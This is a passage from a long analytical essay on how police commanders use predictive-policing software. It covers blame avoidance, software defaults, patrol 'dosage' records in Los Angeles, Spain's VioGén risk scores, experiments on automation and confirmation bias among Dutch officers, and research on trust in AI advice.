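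These results contradict the assumption that following an algorithm halves the blame for a miss. If a miss brings 10 units of blame either way, the captain's expected blame is 1.0 for following the forecast and 0.8 for following personal judgement, so a captain who wanted to avoid blame would choose personal judgement, the more accurate guide.

The assumption may partly hold for one group in the repeat study. People who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 percent more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than people who trusted experts least. A captain whose chief has great faith in the software may therefore be right to fear overruling it. Many other participants thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and this seemed to explain much of the extra blame for following the advice.

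A Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that people held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself. By that standard, the Dutch police would get more of the blame for a biased forecast than a department that had bought PredPol, although the experiment covered discrimination, not missed crimes.

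Advice from a person may also protect a captain from blame better than advice from a computer. In a forecasting experiment, managers generally preferred to share responsibility with a human adviser who could take some of the blame. A captain with similar motives might prefer to cite the district's crime analyst rather than a computer forecast.

This evidence doesn't settle how captains behave, because the people surveyed are not the ones who question captains at CompStat. A chief may be more or less forgiving than the public. One of the NYPD officers quoted by The Village Voice complained that commanders now "follow someone else's orders and decisions and still you're held accountable". If that is typical, following orders offers little protection from blame. Captains might still defer to a forecast if they wrongly expect it to protect them. Few studies measure commanders' motives directly,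 so the idea that they follow forecasts to avoid blame is plausible but largely untested.

### When the forecast becomes a liability

A forecast protects a captain only if the people asking questions accept it as fair. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) draws on 18 interviews with community organisations, researchers and public officials in the Chicago area about a crime prediction algorithm. Some interviewees used evidence that the algorithm was biased to demand changes in how police allocate patrols, while others used it to reject algorithm-based policing altogether. A captain who cites a forecast to justify a patrol gives such critics another reason to object.

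In the invented calculation, public anger might raise the blame for following the forecast from 5 to 9. The expected blame would then be 0.9, against 0.8 for personal judgement, so a captain trying to avoid blame would stop using the software. The wish to avoid blame could therefore explain both a captain who follows every forecast and one who never looks at them. To tell whether this was the captain's reason in either case, researchers would need to know how much blame the captain expected at the time.

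Captains have to answer for their officers' conduct as well as crime figures. New York now holds three-hour ComplianceStat meetings every other week, where senior officials question commanders about body-camera footage and whether officers followed the rules. Half of each meeting covers stops and similar encounters, according to Tisch's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *ComplianceStat and accountability measures* (2025). A forecast may help a commander explain why officers were on a particular block, but it can't justify the officers' decision to stop someone there.

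## How do software and daily routine turn a forecast into a deployment order?

Captains can follow a forecast for months without ever deciding to, because other people often made the choices behind each step of the routine. The software picks which boxes on the map to patrol, someone prints the map, officers take it to their cars, and a computer records their visits.

HunchLab, the software in the Chicago and Philadelphia studies, is a useful example because its maker, Azavea, explained the design in detail to potential customers. Azavea's chief executive, Cheetham (2019), wrote in *Why We Sold HunchLab* that the company sold the software in the autumn of 2018. Later versions may work differently.

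### Ranking the places

HunchLab estimates how many crimes of each type to expect in each square during a shift. Azavea's *NYPD Predictive Policing Questionnaire Response*, written for the New York police, gives the example of 0.001 assaults, 0.02 robberies and 0.03 burglaries. To combine such numbers, the department tells the software how serious each crime is and how much of it patrols can prevent. In simplified form:

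score = Σ expected crimes × seriousness × share that patrols prevent

In the invented example below, the department counts a robbery as 10 and a burglary as 2.

| Square | Expected robberies | Expected burglaries | Score if patrols prevent 20% of both | Score if patrols prevent 10% of robberies and 20% of burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.052 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.042 | 0.037 |

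The expected crimes are the same in both cases, but a different guess about what patrols can prevent moves B ahead of A. Azavea suggested basing the seriousness of crimes on estimates of their cost or on sentencing guidelines, and called the relative importance of crimes "a rather moral question". Only a few users needed administrative access, so a captain who disagreed with the settings might have had to ask headquarters to change them.

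In *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed 18 police analysts and planners and 12 employees of forecasting companies. He points out that if a department doesn't explicitly choose its priorities, the most common and most predictable recorded crimes determine where patrols go. One British officer liked the idea of ranking crimes by sentence length, but realised during the interview that this would leave out urgency and public confidence.

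The Marshall Project (2016) watched police in St. Louis County, Missouri, test HunchLab in December 2015. Sergeant Colby Dolly, an aide to the police chief, had asked for forecasts of only serious felonies that lead to emergency calls. But drunk driving and trespassing each made up about 10 percent of the risk score in the article's breakdown, while homicide made up 0.66 percent. Officers could see which crimes were most likely in a box, but this information wouldn't tell them why trespassing counted for so much.

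### Choosing how many boxes to show

According to Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), the software divided each area's forecast crime by the patrol effort needed there, ranked the areas by the result, and kept as many as the available officers and cars could cover. If there are enough cars for twelve areas, the software leaves out the thirteenth even if its score is almost the same, much as a Dutch square just below the colour threshold stays blank. The captain's list already uses all the available cars, so sending one anywhere else leaves a listed area uncovered.

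St. Louis County used a different rule. Dolly asked for two boxes in every patrol area for each eight-hour shift, whether the area was rich or poor, to avoid concerns about racially disproportionate policing. As a result, a quiet area gets as many boxes as a violent one.

The Los Angeles police had a similar rule for people. Under Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence, each district was supposed to keep a list of at least 12 "Chronic Offenders". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that 44 percent of those with detailed records had at most one arrest for violent crime. The minimum may not fully explain that figure, because districts also chose people inconsistently. Still, the office recommended against requiring a minimum number of names.

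Companies also choose boxes for reasons other than risk. A product manager told Marciniak that the company moved some boxes so that officers wouldn't complain about learning nothing new from the software. Another company considered showing a partly random selection, as HunchLab did in Chicago, to prevent over-policing and keep officers interested. A captain may therefore be wrong to assume that the map shows the riskiest places in the district.

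### The mission sheet

HunchLab labeled its boxes "missions", and the Los Angeles police used the same word for visits to PredPol boxes. The word makes a small probability sound like an assignment. Azavea told the New York police that once a department had chosen its settings, "no manual steps are necessary" to create the missions. Someone could print the maps at the start of each shift, or officers could open them on a computer or tablet.

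In Jennings, the first St. Louis County precinct to use HunchLab, Officer Thomas Keener opened the map in his patrol car. The precinct's commander, Jeff Fuesting, had been interested in predictive policing for years, but Dolly, at headquarters, had decided how many boxes the map would show. According to The Marshall Project's account, Fuesting did not have to approve the boxes before they reached Keener.

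People tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. One reason is that changing the default takes effort. To change the mission sheet, a captain has to find a better place to send officers, tell the watch commander and perhaps explain the decision to a superior.

Suppose a captain thinks a patrol has a 3 percent chance of preventing a crime in a marked box and a 4 percent chance on an unmarked corner. The captain considers preventing one crime worth 600 minutes of his or her own time. Moving the patrol is then worth 0.01 × 600 = 6 minutes. If changing the sheet takes ten minutes, the captain will leave it alone, despite thinking that the corner is the better choice. In general, an override is worth the effort only if:

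(chance on the corner − chance in the box) × value of preventing a crime > effort of the override

With these numbers, the corner would have to be better by more than 10 ÷ 600, or about 1.7 percentage points. When every place has only a few percent chance of crime, few alternatives will be that much better. If the captain had to fill in the sheet by hand each day, naming the corner would take no more effort than naming the box, so the captain would choose the corner.

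In Los Angeles, an analyst drew each LASER Zone, an area with a history of gun crime, on a map. The district's commander could accept the zone, reject it or change its size. Zones stayed in place for at least nine months. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General describes no such approval for the boxes that PredPol's software produced every day. Its review doesn't report how often commanders rejected a zone, so it can't show whether having to approve zones made commanders more critical.

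Software can also make forecasts easier to override. Marciniak reports that both PredPol and HunchLab eventually let senior officers add patrol areas by hand. A captain worried about a corner could then put it on the same map as the forecasts.

The software can make a forecast the default plan, but officers will still patrol their usual streets out of habit unless a supervisor insists on something else. Chicago's boxes also appeared on the map automatically, yet they added only 12 seconds to the time that cars spent there.

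### What officers do with the boxes

Keener began the shift by driving towards the boxes. One covered some dollar stores where Keener had caught shoplifters before and would probably have gone anyway. Calls then took Keener to an overdose, an arrest and a search for burglary suspects. Later, while driving through the corner of a box marked for aggravated assault, Keener noticed a car with heavily tinted windows and pulled it over. Keener smelled marijuana, searched the car and found a pistol.

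Dolly had hoped HunchLab would reduce crime with little effect on residents, but he recognised that it was "telling you where to go" and not what to do. Keener himself chose to stop the car.

HunchLab let analysts and command staff write suggested tactics for different crimes and types of place because, as Azavea put it, patrolling an area at random isn't always the best course. Analysts could also attach notes to the map, for example about a suspect in a series of burglaries. Commanders could therefore influence what officers did in the boxes if they took the time to write the tactics beforehand.

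Because officers disliked being told exactly what to do, one company gave them several boxes and a choice of tactics. Its product manager told Marciniak that this gave them "some agency". But they could choose only from the options on the screen, all of which involved going to a box.

For *The 'uberization of policing'?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 people in and around four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including officers, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector who was helping to develop forecasting software hoped for what he called the "uberization of policing". An app would alert an officer by phone to a nearby hot spot, the officer would tap to accept, and the app would give directions and a task, such as a 20-minute foot patrol.

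The chief inspector and a developer expected officers to resist, so they proposed turning patrol into a game. An officer might score one point for reaching a hot spot and another for checking on a shop that robbers had targeted before. The force could publish the scores, and superiors could praise the top scorers. The chief inspector explained that officers liked to drive on fast main roads and so missed the hot spots on side streets.

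Many of the officers who had used forecasting tools were sceptical. Some said the forecasts told them what they already knew, and others worried about bias in the police records used to make them. A few said they would switch the tools off, while others planned to switch them on but rarely follow the forecasts, which Sandhu and Fussey call "gaming" the game. The head of a digital policing unit couldn't imagine a time when police would "just blindly go and do" what a machine suggested.

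Sandhu and Fussey conclude that officers will use forecasts selectively and that software is unlikely to automate their work. The comparison with Uber is loose because drivers are paid for the jobs they accept, while officers earn the same salary whether or not they accept a hot spot. But the interviews record what people said they did or would do, not where they went on patrol. Senior officers helped the researchers find participants, many of whom worked in intelligence or technology. It is also harder for officers to ignore an app when a supervisor can see the score than to say in an interview that they would.

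### Dosage in Los Angeles

Supervisors who want officers to follow a map need to know whether they do, which was difficult in Los Angeles for years. On her first ride-along there, Sarah Brayne was surprised to see an officer typing in the car's location by hand. The cars had automatic locators, but the department had turned them off because the police union objected, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*. Marciniak found that some companies avoided similar objections elsewhere by tracking the device that displayed the map instead of tracking the car.

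By 2018, most Los Angeles patrol cars were automatically recording the time they spent in LASER Zones. The department called this time "dosage", and its dashboards compared it with crime in each district. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General broke down the 138,498 hours recorded that year.

| Status of the car in a LASER Zone | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not in service | 70,975 | 51% |
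| At the scene, usually of a call | 26,540 | 19% |
| No status recorded | 11,688 | 8% |
| Mostly stops or extra patrol begun by officers | 9,365 | 7% |
| Follow-up at a scene | 6,521 | 5% |
| Everything else | 13,409 | 10% |

About half of the dosage came from parked, empty cars. The department counted them because even an empty police car might deter crime. But three districts had a zone that included a police building, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of the city's total dosage. One of these districts, Hollenbeck, recorded 148 hours a day, while Foothill recorded six. Comparing commanders by dosage would have made Hollenbeck's commander seem far more diligent than Foothill's.

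Officers spent much of the remaining time answering calls, which they would have done without any zones. Stops and extra patrols that officers started themselves took up about half an hour per zone per day. Some cars with no recorded status may also have been on patrol, so the programme's real share could be somewhat higher.

The PredPol figures were no more reliable. One system for tracking time in the prediction boxes relied on officers to log in and out, so time kept accumulating if an officer forgot to log out. The other used the cars' locators. For 2018, the first system recorded 3,877 hours for Devonshire district and the second recorded 901, while Harbor had 9 and 373. A Harbor commander could have looked negligent if the chief checked the first system and reasonably compliant if the chief checked the second.

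The inspectors' review doesn't mention any dosage target, and the department described the programmes as part of a toolkit that districts could adapt. Many districts adapted them, often for reasons the inspectors found compelling. But a chief could easily turn a dashboard's figures into targets, especially if commanders had to answer for them at CompStat meetings.

The hypothetical captain has ten cars and 48 free car-hours per shift. If headquarters required 30 of those hours in the boxes, the captain would have 18 left for the school, the burglary street and everything else. The target would turn advice about where to patrol into a rule for using most of the available time. But if parked cars counted, the captain could leave three empty cars in boxes for the whole 12-hour shift and record 36 hours. The dashboard would then show close compliance with the forecast even if no officer had patrolled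 a box.

More police time in the zones didn't consistently coincide with less crime. In the last quarter of 2018, officers spent 17 percent less time in LASER Zones than a year earlier, and violent crime there was 9 percent lower. The inspectors warned against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons because many other things affect crime. They recommended writing guidelines, reconciling the two sets of PredPol records and keeping police buildings out of the zones. Seven months later, Chief Michel Moore announced changes to PredPol, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

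### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

A patrol map rarely leaves a record of whether the captain agreed with it. Spain's VioGén system, which helps police protect victims of domestic violence, does leave one because it gives each case a risk level that an officer can keep or change. The software bases the level on a questionnaire that officers answer, and the level guides how much protection the victim gets. Accounts of the system usually say that officers can raise the level but not lower it.

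Officers reportedly leave about 95 percent of the scores unchanged. That figure needs confirming against the system's records, including which years and versions it covers. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show how much officers defer to the software, because they may agree with its scores. The table shows two invented groups of officers who each handle 100 cases and change five scores.

| Invented group | Cases where officers disagree with the score | Scores they change | Share of disagreements that lead to a change |
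|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who usually agree | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Officers who often disagree | 40 | 5 | 13% |

Both groups leave 95 percent of the scores unchanged, but only the second often defers to the software. To tell the groups apart, researchers would need to know how officers rated each case before seeing the score.

A one-way override, which lets officers raise a risk score but not lower it, makes the rate of changes even harder to interpret. Suppose that in 25 of the second group's 40 disagreements, the officer thought the risk was lower than the software's score indicated. The rule would block those changes, so the officers would have changed five of the 15 scores they were allowed to change, or 33 percent. Many scores would then have stayed the same because of the rule, not because the officers trusted the software.

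Officers can also make a score match a decision they have already made. Five of the eight Los Angeles districts that the inspectors visited chose some Chronic Offenders through informal referrals. Three of them calculated the official points afterwards to enter the names in the database. Someone who saw only the database might have thought that officers had used the points to choose the names. In principle, a Spanish officer who had already decided how dangerous a case was could answer the questionnaire to produce the matching level.

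## Do police trust software too much, or only when it agrees with them?

A Spanish officer who leaves a VioGén score unchanged may agree with it or may never have questioned it. Failing to question it can reflect automation bias, the tendency to use a computer's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when other signs contradict the output. Agreeing with it can reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes and discount the rest.

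A captain who trusts software too much would follow a forecast that matches the captain's own view, and so would one who trusts software only when it agrees. The two biases lead to different decisions only when the forecast and the captain disagree, so a useful test has to give police some advice they disagree with.

### Rival accounts of how people use advice

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who report an experiment with Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*, write that the evidence for automation bias comes largely from aviation and health care. People in those fields came to use a computer's prompts as what an early definition calls a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A captain who sends a car to a street marked on the software's map, despite hearing that its burglar is in jail, makes an error of commission. Leaving a street alone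 despite a run of complaints, because the map doesn't mark it, is an error of omission.

Automation bias occurs mainly where people have worked with very reliable systems for a long time. A pilot whose autopilot has worked on thousands of flights has some reason to stop checking it. Police captains haven't had that experience with crime forecasts, which marked the right box about 1 percent of the time even in PredPol's most favourable trial.

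People can show confirmation bias without trusting computers, and expertise offers little protection from it. Selten and colleagues cite research on psychiatrists who stuck to wrong preliminary diagnoses. A captain with 20 years in a district could likewise stick to a wrong first judgment about a street.

Laboratory experiments on advice have produced two more findings that seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Experienced professionals in the 2019 experiments gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their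 forecasts less accurate.

The findings are compatible if people trust an algorithm fairly well at first and turn against it once they see it fail. The Philadelphia officers' complaints about three nights of empty squares fit that loss of trust, though a quiet square isn't really a failure.

### Measuring how far advice moves a decision

Experimenters often ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and then let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that they move:

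weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a captain plans to send 2 cars to an area, the software suggests 6, and the captain then sends 5, the weight is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. The table gives more invented examples.

| Captain's plan | Software's advice | Cars sent | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.50 |
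| 5 | 5 | 5 | Undefined |

The captain who went from 5 cars to 6 has the highest weight but added only one car. A negative weight means a captain moved away from the advice. When a captain and the software agree from the start, the formula divides zero by zero, so it can't show whether the captain would have followed the software anyway.

A high weight isn't necessarily too high. If the captain and the software both miss the right number of cars by random amounts, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest squared error on average is:

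best weight = (captain's error)² / [(captain's error)² + (software's error)²]

Errors are given as standard deviations, the typical size of a miss. If a captain is usually off by 3 cars and the software by about 1.7, the captain should give the software's forecast a weight of 0.75, because the squared errors are 9 and about 3, and 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. A captain who used only one of the two estimates would lose the information in the other.

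Nobody knows the right number of cars for a real district, which is one reason experimenters prefer questions with known answers. The formula also requires a plan that the captain made before seeing the advice, and captains who pick up a printed map at the start of a shift may never have made one.

### The Dutch experiment

Selten and colleagues gave officers a task closer to police work, which was to cut off an escape in a survey scenario. In May 2021, four local Dutch police departments forwarded the researchers' online survey to about 400 officers who worked, or had worked, on the street. Of the 152 who responded, 124 finished at least one of the three scenarios, and together they completed 294.

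In one scenario, suspects had robbed a cash machine and driven off in a fast car. A map showed two places where the officer could wait for them, and a mock AI system, modelled on software that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one. Officers had told the researchers beforehand that such robbers almost always head for the motorway, so waiting near the motorway entrance fitted professional judgement and waiting at the other spot went against it.

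The other two scenarios worked the same way. In one, two burglars had fled on a scooter with a German number plate, and the fitting spot was on the fastest route to the border. In the other, a man wanted for a stabbing had driven east in a red car, and the fitting spot was to the east.

For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned officers to see either the fitting or the conflicting recommendation, with or without an explanation. The explanation for the motorway spot, for example, was that robbers often flee that way. Officers chose a spot and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table gives the average ratings, with the number of completed scenarios in brackets.

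| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted professional judgement | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |
| Went against it | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |

Officers trusted advice that conflicted with their own judgment about 0.38 points less than advice that agreed with it (uncertainty range 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers don't blindly trust AI and are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias.

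They see good and bad consequences in officers' tendency to trust software that agrees with them. Officers may catch a faulty recommendation that clashes with what they know, but not one that matches their own mistake. A fair and accurate system may also fail to change the mind of an officer whose judgement is biased.

### What the officers' trust shows

Trusting advice more when it fits one's own judgement can be perfectly reasonable. Take an officer who picks the right one of two spots 80 percent of the time and software that does so 70 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When they agree, the chance that both are right is:

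(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

When they disagree, the chance that the software is the one that is right is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

This officer should trust the software much more when it agrees. To call the pattern a bias, researchers would have to show that officers discount conflicting advice more than its accuracy justifies, and the scenarios had no known right answers.

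The experiment was also a mild test of automation bias. That bias is most visible when people follow advice that other evidence shows to be wrong, but here both spots on each map were defensible. The officers rated how well each recommendation matched their professional judgement, and the published statistics imply averages of roughly 5.2 out of 7 for the fitting advice and 4.2 for the conflicting advice. So officers rated even the conflicting advice as about neutral, and their trust in it was also above the scale's midpoint of 4.

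Trust ratings only weakly predicted officers' choices. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the recommendation by about 28 percent. At that rate, the 0.38-point gap in trust between advice that agreed with officers' views and advice that conflicted with them would change the share of officers who follow it by only about two percentage points. This is an estimate, because the analysis didn't directly compare how often officers followed the two kinds of advice.

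Selten and colleagues had one group choose between the two spots without any recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because they couldn't use it to test their hypotheses. Comparing the other officers with this group would have shown how much the software changed their choices. For example, if 40 percent of officers chose the less obvious spot when the software recommended it, the software would have changed many minds if only 10 percent chose that spot unaided, but would have had no effect if 40 percent did.

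Their statistics still allow a rough estimate of the software's influence. They imply that officers followed the advice in about 170 of the 294 scenarios, or 58 percent. If officers had ignored the software, its randomly assigned recommendations would have matched their choices about half the time, and chance doesn't easily explain the difference. Suppose the software settled the choice in a share s of scenarios and officers ignored it in the rest. Then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.58, so s is about 0.16, or one scenario in six. The software had a real influence in those scenarios, but this estimate can't show whether officers weighed the advice or simply accepted it.

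Among officers who saw advice without an explanation, those whose advice matched their own judgment reported more general trust in technology than those whose advice conflicted with it (5.60 versus 5.03 on a seven-point scale). Selten and colleagues consider this gap small and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it. But the gap is larger than the effect on trust that they report, so some of that effect could reflect who happened to be in each group.

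The participants were street officers making one-off choices in an online survey, with no real suspect to catch. A captain deploying patrols has more time and more options than an officer in a chase, and a superior may ask about the decision. The experiment is good evidence that police can resist a computer's advice, but weaker evidence about how a captain uses the same map every morning.

### Officials, stereotypes and rejected advice

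Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias more directly. They asked participants in the Netherlands to assess teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who read that it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

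In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. It resembles confirmation bias, except that people favor predictions that match a stereotype rather than their professional knowledge.

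Their third experiment used civil servants, who are a closer match for police managers. Again they found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem.

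Comparing an algorithm with an expert shows whether people give computers special treatment, but not whether they trust advice too much, since a captain could be equally uncritical of software and of a crime analyst. Selective adherence would be harder to spot in deployment records, because a captain might accept every predicted crime area in a neighbourhood with a bad reputation and question those elsewhere, yet still have a moderate overall rate of compliance.

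People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written statements were true, with the help of a fictitious lie detector. Some participants used a version that was right 89 percent of the time, and others used one that was right 54 percent of the time. Participants followed the more accurate version more. But the higher the system's confidence in a verdict, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that a statement was a lie. Their involvement didn't improve the system's results, and in some cases made them worse.

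Loconte and colleagues partly explain this by participants' tendency to overrate their own ability to detect lies. Police may have a similar problem, since the Cambridgeshire officers who were most confident about which streets were worst were no more accurate than the others. The social consequences of calling someone a liar may also have mattered. A captain who accepts a box on a map doesn't have to accuse anyone, so captains may find a confident forecast about a place easier to accept than one about a person.

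### What captains already believe about hot spots

A captain's reaction to a forecast should depend on what he or she thinks patrols are for. For *COPS on Dots Doing What?* (2015), the criminologist Cory Haberman interviewed six Philadelphia police captains and observed the department's crime strategy meetings. The captains chose their own tactics but largely agreed on what they were doing in hot spots. They said they were "locking down" the places, disrupting high-risk offenders and teaching potential victims to protect themselves.

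Police commanders gave four reasons why hot spots policing should work. Offenders who see police will reconsider committing a crime. Police can keep offenders and victims away from places where crimes would otherwise happen. Arrests take high-risk people off the street, and better-protected homes and belongings are harder to steal from. *View Inside the "Black Box" of Hot Spots Policing* (Haberman, 2016) presents these beliefs as a causal model that researchers could test. The commanders' views fitted common police tactics and theories of crime control, though the reasoning behind them was complex.

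Haberman's dissertation also compared enforcement with violent crime each month from 2009 to 2013 at 169 of the city's high-crime blocks and intersections. When officers stopped more pedestrians than usual at one of these places, violent crime there was higher in that month and the next. A rise of one standard deviation in stops was associated with roughly 8 to 12 percent more violent crime.

Police may have correctly anticipated an outbreak of violence and still failed to prevent it, so these figures don't show that stops cause violence. They do illustrate how police can keep believing in locking down hot spots after almost any result. A captain can credit a burst of stops if violence then falls, or say that the police were right to be there if it rises. A forecast that marks the same corner gives the captain another reason to continue the stops.

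Six captains in one city can't represent commanders in general, and the interviews were about hot spots, not software. But Taylor and Ratcliffe quote the National Academies' view in 2018 that it was "difficult to distinguish a predictive policing approach from hot spots policing". Both approaches use past crime, and places with a lot of crime tend to keep having it, so a forecast will usually mark places that a captain who believes in hot-spot policing would have patrolled anyway.

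### When agreement looks like deference

A captain might choose 20 boxes to patrol before looking at the software's 20, and find that 17 are the same. If the captain then replaces the other three with the software's, a researcher who saw only the map and the patrol log would record perfect compliance, even though the forecast changed at most three boxes.

Those three are probably close calls. The captain's and the software's choices will easily match on the worst corner in the district, and are more likely to differ on which box should be nineteenth or twentieth. If the captain's choice has a 2.0 percent chance of a crime during the shift and the software's has 2.1 percent, deferring does no harm and may help slightly. Deference on close calls is weak evidence of what the captain would do if the map left out a street where there had just been a shooting.

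Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 90 percent in the earlier calculation depended on the officer and the software making unrelated mistakes. A captain who reads the same crime reports the software uses will share many of its errors. If victims on one estate rarely call the police, both will underestimate crime there, and their agreement will add little to the captain's original 80 percent.

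Suppose a captain regularly sends a car to a street with frequent burglaries. Detectives arrest the burglar on Sunday, but the captain doesn't know, and the software's map still marks the street on Monday. Confirmation bias would lead the captain to accept the forecast because it matches the usual deployment, while automation bias would keep the captain from looking for reasons to doubt it. The captain would send the car in either case, so to find out which bias was at work, a researcher would have to tell the captain about the arrest and see whether the car stayed on that street.

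### Rank and time pressure

Captains may react to advice differently from the street officers in the Dutch experiment, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Captains usually have more experience and may be surer of their judgement, which should make them discount advice, as Logg's professionals did. But an officer who worked a corner last night knows things that a captain has to learn from a report or a map, so the captain has less first-hand knowledge to weigh against the forecast.

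An organisation's rules may matter as much as an individual's psychology. Selten and colleagues describe research by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, who compared similar forecasting systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. So two captains with the same doubts about a box could act differently because one was freer to ignore it.

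Time pressure should encourage automation bias because checking takes time. If comparing one box with the latest reports takes five minutes and the captain has 15 minutes before roll call, the captain can check only three of the 20 boxes, and the other 17 will go out unchecked, whatever the captain thinks of the software. But a captain in a hurry could just as easily ignore the map and send cars to the usual places. Selten and colleagues recommend field experiments because officers on duty often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, and an online survey doesn't reproduce those conditions.

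### Long use

Most experiments on computer advice can't show what happens after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They describe how automation bias can grow as people stop checking, how alert fatigue can lead people to ignore the system, and how people can gradually learn when to rely on it.

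Learning when to rely on advice seems to require knowing whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first, 123 students answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some students the chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations, for others in half of them, and for the rest in none. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the chatbot argued against whatever answer the student had given.

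In the fifth conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95 percent of participants if it had always been right, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. People had learned from its record, but not enough. The researchers expected about 40 percent to switch by chance, given how unsure participants were of their original answers.

When Jones and colleagues stopped telling people the correct answers, the chatbot's record no longer helped people judge it. A consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and a consistently right one 38 percent. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

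Captains are much like the participants who never saw the answers, because patrolling the boxes reveals little about a forecast's accuracy. Captains who start out trusting the software may find nothing in their daily work to correct that trust, while those who mistake quiet boxes for errors may become too dismissive.

The students were also easier to persuade than a captain is likely to be. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, and across the conversations people were harder to persuade the more confident they had been in their answer. Unlike a map, a chatbot can argue back, and in a later experiment plain written hints were much less persuasive than conversations. The result about feedback probably applies to captains better than the rates of persuasion do.

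Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that would distinguish a first reaction from a lasting habit. The table applies them to an invented captain and shows how many of 100 patrols go to places a later review judges sensible.

| Captain's situation | Sensible patrols per 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had forecasts | 60 |
| First day with forecasts | 66 |
| After a year with forecasts | 63 |
| After the same year, on the first day without them | 55 |

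The immediate effect is 66 − 60 = 6 more sensible patrols. The habituation effect is 63 − 66 = −3, perhaps because the captain has stopped checking the boxes. Their sum is the global effect of 3, which compares a year with forecasts to never having had them. The skilling effect is 55 − 60 = −5, so the captain now chooses places less well without the software than a captain who never had it.

An experiment with a single session, such as the Dutch one, can measure only the immediate effect. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving the system to some people and taking it away from others, both at staggered dates, while some have it throughout and some never do. A police force could do this with its district commanders, but it would need many of them.

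A loss of skill would also distort the weight of advice. After a year of using the map, the captain may plan by recalling last week's boxes. The software then suggests almost the same places, so the weight is undefined for most of them and the captain appears to agree with the software without being persuaded. Taking the forecasts away for a few weeks would show whether the captain could still plan independently.

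## Whose judgement reaches the captain when analysts stand in between?

At one Dutch police station, the staff who prepared advice for police managers gradually replaced the software's forecasts with their own conclusions. Nobody told the managers, who went on following the advice.

Waardenburg studied the station from October 2016 to April 2019. The station used the Crime Anticipation System, national software that colours squares on a map by their predicted risk. She spent 565 hours observing the intelligence officers, who turned the forecasts into advice, and attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings. She also conducted 33 interviews, 13 with police managers, eight with intelligence officers, seven with data scientists and five with patrol officers. She later published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

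### From a full list to a single slide

Before the police used the forecasts, the intelligence officers looked up crime figures and suspects for colleagues. The job had low status. One intelligence officer, quoted in *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, called it a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses".

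After a trial of the software in five large cities, evaluators from the Dutch police academy recommended a bigger role for these officers. The officers would update the forecasts to reflect local events such as a burglar's arrest, add details such as the usual method of the crime, and work out why a place was at risk. The updates could keep a manager from sending a car to a street when the burglar who had targeted it was already in jail. The data scientists who built the software assumed that the officers could do all this without understanding the model.

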